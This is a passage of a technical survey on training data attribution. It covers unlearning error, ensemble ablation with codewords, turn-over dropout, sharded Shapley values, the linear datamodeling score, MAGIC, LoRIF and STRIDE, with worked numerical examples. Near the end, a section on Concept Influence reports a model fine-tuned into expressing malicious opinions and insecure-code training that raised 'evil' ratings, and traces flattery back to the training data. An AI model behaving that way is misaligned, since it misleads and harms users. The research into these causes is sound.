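The estimated contribution of S is the full model's score minus the unlearned model's. Adding and subtracting the retrained model's score splits it into two parts:

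estimate = (full − retrained) + (retrained − unlearned).

The first part is the true effect and the second is the unlearning error. If the full model scores 0.80, the retrained one 0.78 and the unlearned one 0.70, the estimate is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, five times the true effect. A deletion that is too weak makes the estimate too small. If the unlearned model scores 0.795, the estimated effect of S is only 0.005. Most subsets of a large training set have small effects, so the error can easily exceed the effect being measured.

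Someone who only wants to rank the sources can tolerate more error. Suppose X has a true effect of 0.02 and Y has one of 0.05. If unlearning adds 0.08 to both effects, the estimates are 0.10 and 0.13. The order and the difference are right, but paying in proportion to the estimates would give X 43% of the money instead of 29%. If unlearning instead doubles every effect, the order and the shares are right but the total is wrong.

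The ranking can be wrong when the errors differ. Suppose the true effects are 0.02 for source X and 0.05 for source Y. With errors of 0.08 for X and 0.01 for Y, the estimates are 0.10 and 0.06, and X wrongly ranks first. The estimates rank two sources correctly whenever the errors differ by less than the true effects do, so sources that contributed about equally are the easiest to misrank.

A researcher can make the errors more alike by treating every source the same way. Isonuma and Titov, for instance, drew 10,000 examples from each dataset so that a large dataset did not get more steps of gradient ascent than a small one. But the same number of steps can do more damage for one dataset than for another. Ascent on ordinary web text may harm the model's general English, while ascent on code may not. The web text would then get credit for knowledge that many other sources also supplied.

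This kind of error can be large for duplicates. Suppose that unlearning A also erases everything the model learned from B, because the examples are the same. Accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so A's leave-one-out contribution appears to be 0.2 instead of 0. The same happens for B, and both now rank above C. The Shapley values stay correct in this case, because A now raises accuracy by 0.2 only when it is added after B, rather than only when it is added before, and that is still half the orders. More generally, the gains in any order add up to the score with everything minus the score with nothing, so errors in the intermediate models can shift credit among the sources but cannot change the total. Shifted credit is still wrong if the sources are not interchangeable, and an error in the model with everything unlearned does change the total.

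Researchers can cancel some errors by measuring the loss under the same conditions before and after unlearning. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and its loss on a picture depends heavily on which random noise it has to remove. Suppose the loss varies by about 0.1 from one noise sample to another, while unlearning changes it by 0.01. If the researcher uses different noise before and after unlearning, the variation hides the effect. Using the same noise both times removes most of the variation. MUCS reuses one set of 100 noise samples for every training image. Without this, its score on captioned photographs fell by 19%, a larger drop than any other change to the method caused.

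Taking steps in both directions cancels another kind of error. Suppose a step of size s changes the loss on a training passage by as + bs², where a measures the passage's connection to the generated text and b measures the damage that a step in either direction would do. With s = 0.1, ascent raises the loss by 0.10 on an unrelated passage with a = 0 and b = 10, but by only 0.05 on a related one with a = 0.5 and b = 0. Subtracting the loss after an equal descent step leaves 2as, which is 0 for the unrelated passage and 0.10 for the related one. Berdoz and colleagues offer a different explanation for the benefit of using both directions, which is that ascent and descent capture complementary signals. In their test with the top three Wikipedia passages, the probability of the generated text changed by 101% with both directions, 83% with ascent alone and 23% with descent alone.

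Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors but not systematic ones, and it can require many repeats. If accuracy varies by half a percentage point between training runs, estimating a subset's effect with a standard error of 0.05 points takes about 200 runs with the subset and 200 without. Ko and colleagues note that random variation in training often exceeds the effect of a single example, so even retraining ranks individual examples unreliably unless researchers repeat it many times.

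Errors in measured contribution can also come from the training example rather than the deletion. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that compare gradients, without unlearning. Earlier studies had found that a few training examples score high for almost every output, partly because their gradients are large. If such scores set royalties, the owners of those examples would receive part of almost every payment.

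Han and colleagues split each score into three parts: the training example's average over all outputs, what the example adds for a group of similar outputs, and what remains for one output. They tested four music generators fine-tuned on 30,000 ten-second clips, and found that the first two parts were too large to ignore with every method. Subtracting the average would cancel an error that affects all of an example's scores equally, but it would also cancel real influence, because removing the examples with the highest averages and fine-tuning again changed the model's overall behaviour more than removing random ones did. The problem may be smaller for unlearning, since the images that ranked highest for different pictures in the MUCS experiments overlapped little more than random selections would.

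## Measuring a source's contribution by switching off model parts

Unlearning leaves errors because it is applied after the model has trained on the data. A developer who plans ahead can instead train separate parts of a model on different subsets of the data. Switching off every part trained on a given source then leaves a working model that was never trained on that source. SISA's shards allow this, but switching off a shard removes every source in it. To isolate single sources, the developer has to give each source its own combination of parts.

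### A codeword for each source

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, do this with an ensemble of diffusion models. Every member predicts the noise in the same unfinished picture, and the ensemble uses the average prediction. Each data source, such as one photograph or all of one artist's paintings, has a codeword of ones and zeros. A one in the third position, for example, means that the third member trains on that source. All codewords contain the same number of ones. With four members and two ones per codeword, there is room for six sources:

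| Source | Codeword | Members that train on it | Members left after removing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 | none |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 | 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

Switching off members 1 and 2 removes A but leaves every other source with at least one member. This works for any source, because all codewords have the same number of ones, and two different sets of the same size cannot contain one another. If codewords could have different numbers of ones, a source with the codeword 1000 would be removed along with A.

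To find out what A contributed to a picture, the researcher generates it again from the same random noise, using only the remaining members. If the new picture is very different, A may have mattered.

If half the bits in each codeword are ones, an ensemble of n members can handle about 2ⁿ/√n sources, up to a constant factor. The exact capacity is 20 sources for 6 members, 252 for 10, and 705,432 for 22. Each extra member nearly doubles the capacity, so the number of members needed grows only logarithmically with the number of sources. A million sources require only 23 members, whereas leave-one-out retraining would require a million and one models.

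Generating the pictures is still slow because the ensemble has to regenerate each one for every source. This took a few minutes per picture with 256 sources and a few days with 50,000.

### Differential ablation

Dai and Gifford also offer a faster approximation, differential ablation. It gives each member a weight, which is 1 in the full ensemble. Removing A from the four-member ensemble changes the weights from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 2, 2), so that the remaining members still produce an average. Differential ablation calculates how fast the finished picture changes as each weight starts to change, and assumes that this rate stays constant until the weights reach their new values. The influence function makes the same assumption about the weights of training examples.

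Suppose an ensemble has two members, which predict 3 and 1, and its output is the square of their weighted average. The full ensemble outputs 4 and the second member alone outputs 1, so removing the first member lowers the output by 3. At weights (1, 1), the output changes at a rate of 6 per unit of the first weight and 2 per unit of the second. Moving the weights to (0, 2) therefore gives an estimated change of −6 + 2 = −4, a larger drop than the actual 3.

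The approximation also fails to distinguish some sources. Removing F changes the four weights to (2, 2, 0, 0), the opposite of the change for A. The estimated changes to the picture are therefore also opposite and equal in size, so ranking by size always ties A and F. A developer can avoid such ties by never using two opposite codewords, but this halves the capacity.

### The comparison with 385 retrained models

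Dai and Gifford compared ablation with retraining on small subsets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble of 16 members on 384 images, treating each image as a separate source. They also trained 385 single models, one on all the images and 384 that each left out a different image. These models had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order, with a black image replacing the missing one.

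The ensemble and the single models generate different pictures, so the researchers could not compare the results directly. For each generated picture, they listed the eight training images whose removal changed it most, and the eight that looked most like it. They then counted how often the two lists had at least one image in common, out of 1,024 generated pictures:

| Method | One dataset | The other dataset |
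|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 272 | 296 |
| Retraining | 283 | 306 |
| Differential ablation | 838 | 659 |
| Expected by chance | 159 | 159 |

Ablation and retraining gave similar counts, both well above chance. But this is indirect evidence, because the two methods could match the visual lists equally often while choosing different images. Retraining once per image is also a noisy standard. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects was close to zero until the researchers averaged over many random seeds, and approached 90% with hundreds of seeds. Dai and Gifford's matched starting weights should reduce this noise but may not remove it.

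The count of 838 is harder to explain, because differential ablation approximates ablation and so should have scored about 272. In at least 566 of the 1,024 cases, differential ablation's list overlapped with the visual one and ablation's did not, so the two methods chose different top eight images for more than half of the pictures. Dai and Gifford report that differential ablation accurately predicts the effects of ablation in other tests, but it evidently did not predict which images ablation would rank highest here.

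One possible reason is that switching off half the members changes the picture a lot, whichever source the researcher wants to remove, and this hides the small effect of a single image. A derivative avoids this problem because it measures the effect of a tiny step. Differential ablation may therefore be good at finding images that pushed the output in some direction, which is different from finding what the ensemble would have generated without them. The higher count does not make it the better method, since a training image can look like the output without having caused it.

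In a simpler test, each of the ten image classes was one source. Removing a class made the model generate it less often, and ablation reduced it by about as much as retraining did. An effect this large is much easier to reproduce than the effect of one image.

### Pictures that depend on no single source

With a few hundred training images, the sources that ranked highest by differential ablation usually looked like the generated picture, but with tens of thousands they often did not. In full ablation, even removing a training image that was a near-copy of the generated picture could leave the output almost unchanged.

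Dai and Gifford measure this with the counterfactual radius, the largest change that removing any one source makes to a picture. Across 23 ensembles, the radius shrank steadily as the training set grew. They extrapolate that with 100 million training images, far more than the 162,770 in their largest dataset, no single removal would make a visible difference. The trend was less certain under other measures of visual difference, and for two of the four it was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

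If the radius is exactly zero, the picture is unattributable, meaning that removing any one source leaves every pixel the same. Dai and Gifford looked for such pictures with an ensemble that generates digits in pure black and white, where small changes in the calculation often don't change the pixels. They found 14 among 3,731. The data came from 190 sources of about 316 digits each, and each of the ensemble's 20 members was trained on about a tenth of it. Removing a source thus switched off only about two members, a much smaller change than losing half the ensemble.

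An unattributable picture still depends on the training data as a whole. Removing one of two copies of a photograph may change nothing. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributable pictures might fall outside existing copyright standards, since the model could have generated them without access to any particular work. That argument is weak when several sources contain copies of the same work.

### The ensemble as a substitute

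Ablation measures a source's contribution exactly, but only for the ensemble, which most developers would not otherwise train. A single diffusion model trained on all the data produced better pictures in 17 of the 23 comparisons, as judged by Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure where lower is better. On 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the single model scored 4.2 and the ensemble 5.0. The ensemble did better on some of the larger datasets, such as 8,192 handwritten digits, where it scored 2.0 and the single model 3.7. A company that has already trained one large model cannot use this method to find out what its sources contributed.

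Switching off members also has its own effect on accuracy. If losing half the ensemble lowers accuracy by 3 points and losing the source lowers it by 1, the measured contribution is 4. The ranking of sources can stay the same, because every source has the same number of members. A codeword assigned to no source can be used to estimate the extra loss. Switching off its members removes the usual number but leaves every source with at least one. In the four-member example, members 3 and 4 would be such a control if F's codeword were left unused. Removing a source can also change the influence of the others. If F is in use, removing A gives F's data more weight in the average, because both remaining members trained on F.

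Removing several sources can leave few or no ensemble members. In the example, removing A and B leaves only member 4, which removes D's contribution too, and removing A and F leaves no members. If each source trains half of 22 members, removing two random sources leaves about five or six members, and removing five usually leaves none or one. Computing Shapley values requires scores for many such combinations. Codewords with fewer ones allow more removals, but they give each member less data and reduce the number of sources that can have distinct codewords. With two ones in 20 positions, only 190 sources fit.

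### A mask for each training example

Turn-over dropout puts many overlapping subnetworks inside one network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random set of units at each training step. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, instead give every training example a fixed mask that switches off about half the units whenever the network trains on that example. Flipping the mask turns on the units that the example never updated, and this subnetwork stands in for a model trained without it. The estimated influence of example z on a test example is

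L(flipped mask of z, test example) − L(mask of z, test example),

where L is the loss. This takes two passes through one trained network. A random seed can recreate each mask when needed, so the developer does not have to store them. Estimating the influence of 10,000 examples on one prediction of BERT, a language model, took 35 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for influence functions.

With flipped masks, the loss on training examples stayed close to the loss on test examples, as expected if the subnetworks had not learned the training examples. The method lowered accuracy by varying amounts. A BERT classifier of film reviews fell from 90.0% to 88.3% with 5,000 training examples, but only from 90.5% to 90.2% with 20,000. An image classifier fell from 92.0% to 86.2%, and adding ordinary dropout brought it back to 91.3%. The researchers masked only the image classifier's later layers, because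 masking every layer had made training unstable. The early layers therefore learned from every image, and flipping a mask could not remove what they had learned.

An example z can also affect its flipped subnetwork indirectly. Kobayashi and colleagues describe this subnetwork as untouched by z, but another example's mask usually turns on some units from both halves. If training on z has already enabled its own half to produce part of the answer for that other example, the error is smaller, and training on it changes the units in the flipped half less than it would have without z. Separately trained ensemble members avoid this problem.

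Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, prove that such co-adaptation can happen in a simplified network. They let an example update only one designated neuron, and show that removing the neuron afterwards does not recover the model that training without the example would have produced. In a language model trained on children's stories, removing the designated neurons harmed predictions on new stories more the longer the model had trained.

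Later studies tested whether turn-over dropout's scores are useful, but did not compare them with leave-one-out retraining. Kobayashi and colleagues had earlier removed the 1% of film reviews that seemed most harmful for classifying electronics reviews. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.3%, a small gain given the variation between runs. *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2021) used the scores in the same way to clean a dataset. In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) masked all the layers of a small network and gave 20,000 handwritten digits random labels. Those digits got higher memorisation scores than correctly labelled ones, as expected, because a network can only fit a random label by memorising it.

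A related design adds shared units that learn from every example. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave each image a few neurons of its own alongside the shared ones, and switched off all the image-specific neurons after training. Most of the supposedly clean images that the classifier then got wrong were either mislabelled or ambiguous and unusual. Ghosal and colleagues extended the idea to language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. Switching off the text-specific neurons closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated training stories and new ones. This comparison mainly measures how much the model memorised, and is a poor measure of a story's whole contribution because the shared neurons keep any general skill the model learned from the story.

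### Language models made from separate parts

For large language models, it may be more practical to give each source its own part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public model and has each data owner train an extra module on private data while the public model stays frozen. Developers can then combine any set of owners' modules, and leave out the rest, without further training. The combined models have up to 37 billion parameters. This method needs one module per owner, whereas the number of members in Dai and Gifford's ensemble grows only with the logarithm of the number of sources. A module also never trains on another owner's data, so the results may not apply to a model trained on all the data together.

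Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, tested a similar shortcut against real training. They trained copies of one language model on separate parts of a text collection, then averaged the copies' parameters to imitate a model trained on several parts. Across 50 pairs of parts from academic papers, the averaged and jointly trained models' scores at predicting other kinds of text had a correlation of 0.96. For 231 pairs of academic fields, they calculated that averaging would take 640 hours of processor time and joint training 2,688.

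All the copies had gone through the same long initial training, and Na and colleagues do not know how much of it averaging requires. They also compared only mixtures with the same number of parts. These comparisons may be enough to rank ten sources, because leaving out any one of them leaves nine, but they do not show how much a source contributed, which requires comparing nine sources with ten.

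### Shapley values for sharded models

When a developer trains in shards, the value of someone's data can depend on who else is in the shard. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Data Valuation Meets the Right to Be Forgotten in Model Markets*, give an example with three data owners. Owners 1 and 2 share a shard, and owner 3 has one alone. The model is worth these amounts:

| Owners included | Value |
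|---|---|
| Any one owner | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 |
| All three | 12 |

Owners 1 and 3 are interchangeable, so the ordinary Shapley value gives each of them 2.67 and gives owner 2 the remaining 6.67. But if the two shards are the players instead, the shard with owners 1 and 2 gets 10. Those owners get 9.33 in total as individuals, so they would have reason to ask for payment by shard.

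The sharded Shapley value settles this by averaging only over orders in which the members of a shard arrive one after another. That rules out the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. In the four remaining orders, owner 1 adds 2, 8, 0 and 2, an average of 3. Owner 2 gets 7 and owner 3 gets 2, so the shard's total is 10 whichever way one calculates it. However, owner 1 now gets 50% more than owner 3 for equally useful data, only because the developer put owners 1 and 2 in the same shard.

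The restriction also reduces the training needed, because at most one shard is incomplete at any point in an allowed order. The developer can include or exclude complete shards by switching their networks on or off, and has to train a new network only for the incomplete one. Exact calculation is still infeasible with many owners, so Xia and colleagues sample the orders. When an owner leaves, they estimate how much the remaining owners' values change instead of recalculating them from scratch, which reduced the time at least tenfold.

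### Valuing data that may be withdrawn

Recalculating the values each time an owner withdraws data takes time, and some owners might have to return money. *DeRDaVa* (Tian, Sim and colleagues, 2023) accounts for the chance of withdrawal when it first sets the values. It computes a source's Shapley value for every group of sources that might remain, counts it as zero if the source itself has left, and averages the results, weighted by each group's probability.

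Suppose A and B are duplicates that raise accuracy by 0.2, alone or together, so each has an ordinary Shapley value of 0.1. Now suppose A will certainly stay, while B has a 30% chance of leaving:

- A gets 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13.
- B gets 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.07.

A gets a higher value because it preserves the model's accuracy if B leaves. Multiplying each ordinary value by the probability of staying would give A only 0.10, which leaves out this benefit. In simulated withdrawals, the recalculated values varied widely but averaged almost the same as the values Tian and colleagues had assigned in advance.

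A cautious developer can use a variant that considers only the worst outcomes. In the example, the worst 30% of outcomes are those in which B leaves, so A gets the full 0.2 and B gets nothing. Both versions depend on estimates of who will leave, and the payments give owners a reason to overstate how likely they are to stay. Tian and colleagues leave preventing this misreporting to future work.

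## How closely the contribution scores match retraining

A contribution score predicts the result of retraining, so it can be checked directly by retraining. Isonuma and Titov did this for UnTrac by leaving out each of eight datasets in turn. Doing the same for each of a million training examples is infeasible, so researchers instead retrain on random subsets of the data and compare the results with the scores' predictions.

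### The linear datamodeling score

A datamodel is a function that predicts a trained model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well such predictions work when they are simple sums. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate it like this:

1. Choose random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test question.
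3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

Suppose four training examples, A, B, C and D, have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for one test question, and a researcher trains on four pairs:

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Actual probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 60% |
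| A and C | 5 | 70% |
| B and D | 2 | 50% |
| C and D | 1 | 40% |

The scores put the first two subsets in the wrong order. Two ranks are off by one, so the LDS is 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Researchers usually average the LDS over many test questions.

Multiplying every score by ten would leave the LDS at 0.8, because the LDS compares only rankings. A high LDS therefore doesn't show whether a source raised accuracy by one point or ten. The LDS also depends on how much data the researcher removes. Some experiments drop 1% of the examples and others drop half, so their LDS values are not comparable. People also want to value sources such as a newspaper's archive, which are very different from the random subsets used to compute the LDS.

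### One run or the average run

Suppose removing an article raises a model's loss on some question by 0.3 with one random seed and lowers it by 0.1 with another. The article helped by 0.1 on average, but it harmed the model trained with the second seed.

Both answers are correct, but they serve different purposes. A publisher who wants to know how the article affected a model already on the market needs the answer for that model's training run. A developer deciding whether to license the article for the next model needs the average across runs, because the next run will use a new seed.

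Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction accordingly:

(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome across seeds.

If every outcome comes from a fresh run, no scoring method can reduce the second term, which also limits the LDS. If half the variation among retrained models comes from the seed, even a perfect prediction of the average outcome has a correlation of only about 0.71 (the square root of a half) with single runs.

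Researchers can raise that limit by training several models on each subset and averaging them, or remove it by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that only the data can change the outcome. Ilyas and Engstrom call the second approach single-model attribution. Perfect answers for individual runs would also give the average, but the average does not give the answer for any particular run.

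Unlearning-based scores start from one trained model, but gradient ascent does not repeat that model's training run without the deleted data. The scores are therefore not guaranteed to be closer to the effect of removing the data from that run than to the average effect across runs.

### Differentiating through a training run

For a linear model, a formula gives each example's influence function at the minimum of the loss. Training a neural network usually stops short of a minimum, and the final weights depend on the steps that led to them, so most methods only approximate the influence function. MAGIC calculates it exactly by differentiating through every step of the training run.

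Suppose a model consists of a single number, θ, which starts at 0. Each training step moves θ halfway towards one example's value, and the example's weight multiplies the size of the move. Step 1 uses example A, with a value of 4, so θ becomes 2. Step 2 uses example B, with a value of 6, so θ becomes 4.

MAGIC works backwards through training. Raising B's weight changes the final θ at a rate of 2, the size of B's step. Raising A's weight changes θ at a rate of 2 after the first step, but the second step halves any earlier difference, which leaves a rate of 1. MAGIC therefore predicts a final θ of 3 without A and 2 without B, and retraining gives exactly those values. With both examples removed, however, the prediction is 4 − 1 − 2 = 1, while θ would stay at 0.

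With real networks, Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of the training data and compared predicted and actual losses, keeping all the randomness fixed. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Two well-known approximate methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached at most about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly. Its accuracy fell as the dropped share grew towards 20%, for the same reason that the prediction failed when both A and B were missing.

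MAGIC leads TRAK and EK-FAC partly because the test used fixed training runs, while those two methods aim to predict the average over random seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom did not compare MAGIC with any unlearning-based score.

For each test question, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this took 15 minutes on one processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But TRAK and EK-FAC need little extra computation for more questions, whereas MAGIC would need the equivalent of thousands of training runs for a thousand questions. A single MAGIC calculation can still measure every training example's contribution to a whole benchmark, because the output can be any one number, including the benchmark's average loss. UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for each dataset, although it can start from the finished model alone.

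The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the rate only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out what the data used in those steps contributed during them.

### Credit during training

In-Run Data Shapley, from *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), assigns credit to training examples while the model trains. At each step, it divides the fall in validation loss among the examples in the current batch. For a small step, this fall is roughly a sum of separate terms, one per example, so each example's Shapley value for the step is roughly its own term. Each term is the same kind of gradient product that TracIn uses. An example's value for the run is the sum of its values over the steps, and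 the values of all the examples add up to the total fall in loss.

Each step starts from wherever the actual run had got to. The method therefore does not account for how later steps would have changed if an earlier example had been missing. In the two-step model, with θ itself as the score, this gives a different division from retraining:

| Rule | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the example and rerunning | 1 | 2 | 3 |
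| Shapley value from rerunning on every subset | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A gets more credit in the last row because the second step's erosion of A's effect does not count against it.

The method also has two practical restrictions. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the developer must have the validation data before training starts, so the method cannot value data for a test chosen later. The original version assumes plain gradient steps and, according to *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026), does not extend directly to Adam, a very common optimiser. Unlearning Shapley has neither restriction because it works on a finished model. But it is meant to estimate a different quantity, the one in the middle row of the table, so the two methods could disagree even if both were free of error.

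### 2,550 training runs

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) made influence functions practical for larger language models by compressing the gradients. Influence methods often store a gradient for every training example. For one layer of a small model, each gradient might be a 192 by 192 grid of 36,864 numbers. In its most compressed form, LoRIF stores only 384 numbers, made up of one column and one row whose products approximate the grid.

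They checked the scores against actual leave-one-out effects on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The training data was 1,024 Wikipedia passages, and they picked 50 of these at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the passages and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen passages, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, all the models had the same starting weights and saw the data in the same order. Leaving out a passage reduced its batch from eight passages to seven, so the later batches did not shift.

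Li and colleagues then averaged the effects over the 50 seeds, so the results describe the training procedure rather than any single run. Across 487 test passages, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores the full grids.

The correlations are modest for such a carefully controlled test. Some of the disagreement may be noise that remained after 50 seeds. The stated margins of error, about ±0.01, cover only the choice of test passages, and a different set of 50 training passages could have given somewhat different results.

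The scores were better at separating helpful from harmful data in bulk. On the full collection of 232,585 passages, Li and colleagues removed the 1% with the highest scores for a given test passage and retrained. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by 2.9 on average. Removing the 1% with the lowest scores lowered it by 0.7. These averages cover only ten test passages, and removing data also shortened the training.

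Retraining their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, was infeasible, so they took one more training step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much more likely the test answer became, much as Berdoz and colleagues did. On GPT2-small, gradient-based methods with a higher LDS also did better on this test, which makes it a reasonable way to compare such methods. A method based on similarity of internal activity did not fit this pattern.

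Li and colleagues did not test an unlearning-based score either. Both LoRIF and UnTrac have beaten GradDot, the plain dot product of gradients, but UnTrac's correlations come from leaving out eight whole datasets, so we can't tell from the published numbers which of the two is more accurate.

### When effects do not add up

The LDS adds up the scores of single examples. This works if the effect of removing a group equals the sum of the effects of removing each member alone, which can fail to hold in two simple ways.

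Duplicates are one, as when two articles both give the year a bridge opened. Complementary articles are the other. Suppose that one article says a treaty was signed in the year the bridge opened, while another says the bridge opened in 1932. The model needs both to date the treaty. If knowing the answer is worth 20 percentage points, the effects are:

| Pair of articles | Removing either one | Sum of the two effects | Removing both |
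|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Complementary | 20 | 40 | 20 |

No additive score can correctly predict both the effect of removing a single article and the effect of removing the pair. Leave-one-out effects are correct for single articles, while scores fitted to the results of training on random halves of the data are correct for pairs. In a random half, a duplicate matters only when the other copy is missing, and a complementary article matters only when its partner is present. Each happens about half the time, so every article gets a score of 10 and each pair gets 20. These are also the Shapley values. A score of 10 overstates the effect of removing one duplicate from the full data and understates the effect of removing one complementary article.

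Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested influence estimates on real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, expecting large errors. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each holding between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained logistic regressions without each group. To try to make the estimates fail, they filled many groups with examples that had similar features or that all pushed one prediction the same way. The summed influence scores were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99.

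Koh and colleagues could not fully explain this, and they showed that it need not happen. If a group consists of k copies of one example, each with leverage h, the influence estimate is about 1 − kh times the true effect. At h = 0.05, it finds 95% of the effect of a single copy but only half the effect of ten. A group of copies can therefore rank below a group of varied examples that matters less. On artificial data, they even made the estimate point in the wrong direction. (Rescaled influence functions correct for each example's own leverage, but not for the copies around it.)

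Koh and colleagues also tested naturally occurring groups, including the sentences that individual crowdworkers had written for a language dataset. The rank correlation with retraining was still 0.77 to 0.86. The number of examples a person had written did not predict that person's influence, so paying by the sentence would have poorly reflected each person's contribution. These results were all for logistic regression, and Koh and colleagues left neural networks as an open question.

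Another option is to score the group as a whole. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* measures how much less certain a model would be about a test input without the group. In practice it selects examples one at a time, always taking the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty. Suppose the uncertainty starts at a variance of 1 and the noise in each example has a variance of 0.1. A perfectly relevant example lowers the uncertainty to 0.09. Adding an identical copy lowers it only to 0.05, so the copy gets little credit.

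However, the calculation does not use the examples' labels once the network is trained. A mislabelled photograph gets the same score as a correctly labelled one, so the method is unsuitable for deciding whom to pay.

### Individual scores from group measurements

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on additivity. It measures only the effects of groups of examples, then works out which individual examples would explain those effects.

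Seven examples, numbered 1 to 7 in binary, show how this can work. Each example belongs to the first, second or third group if its number has a one in that position, so example 5 (101) is in the first and third groups. If those two groups each change a prediction by 0.2 and the second group does not change it, the cause could be example 5 alone, with an effect of 0.2, or examples 4 (100) and 1 (001), with an effect of 0.2 each. STRIDE selects the explanation with the smallest total effect, which is example 5. This is sensible if only a few examples affect any one prediction, but wrong if many of them have small effects.

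The largest experiment had 11.4 million training examples and 1,000 overlapping groups. If about 50 examples matter and effects add up exactly, the theory suggests that roughly 600 groups are needed, up to a constant factor.

Training 1,000 models would take far too much compute, so Dagli and colleagues freeze the original model and learn a small correction to its internal activity for each group. Each correction should improve predictions on the group's own examples and leave other predictions unchanged. A third term in the loss penalises corrections whose effects are not additive. Because the corrections are trained to satisfy the method's assumption of additivity, they are not evidence that the effects of actual retraining are additive.

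The independent check is the LDS, computed with 256 subsets of the pretraining data. On four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.18. The best earlier method, AirRep, scored 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models. It was too slow to run on the largest, where it would have taken an estimated 116 hours, compared with 9.9 for STRIDE. Even so, a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the rankings. On fine-tuned models, STRIDE scored higher than AirRep on two datasets and lower on two. None of the methods in these comparisons used unlearning.

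Another of their experiments shows why finding similar text is different from measuring influence. They planted copies of mathematics problems in the training data and searched for them with AirRep, which found 90% of the copies when the model had memorised the problem and 94% when it had not.

### Attributing a behaviour instead of an answer

Most of these methods trace one output at a time, which makes it harder to find the data that made a model flatter its users. Any single flattering answer also has a topic, such as a poem or a tax return, so the scores may pick out training texts on that topic rather than the texts that led to the flattery.

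*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi, 2026) changes the influence formula by replacing the gradient of the loss on a single test answer with the gradient of the model's internal activity along a particular direction. The direction can come from a sparse autoencoder or from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the behaviour from the activity.

FAR.AI, the research organisation behind *Concept Influence*, describes the difference in its summary of the paper. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on data that made it express malicious opinions, then looked for the cause of one answer about violent revenge. Ordinary influence functions picked out clusters of text on legal terms and tax relief, because such words appeared in the question. Concept Influence picked out text about historical oppression and criminality.

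The scores were tested by filtering the data and fine-tuning again. On a dataset of insecure computer code, training on everything gave a model that a judge rated about 1% "evil". Training only on the examples with the highest influence raised this to about 10%. The scores evidently found examples that encourage the behaviour, but the test does not show how much those examples contributed to the original model, because the filter also removed harmless examples that would have diluted their effect.

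The size of the advantage over ordinary influence functions is less clear. According to FAR.AI's summary, Concept Influence did better on every dataset, but according to the paper's abstract, its performance was only comparable, with much less computation. The speed comes mainly from simpler versions that score each text by its activity along the direction, without computing gradients. These run over 20 times faster but do worse when the training data differ a lot from the situations in which the behaviour appears. Neither account gives an LDS. The result also depends on the direction. If the probe has learned to detect rude language instead of the intended behaviour, the scores will reflect rudeness.

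### Unlearning with contribution scores

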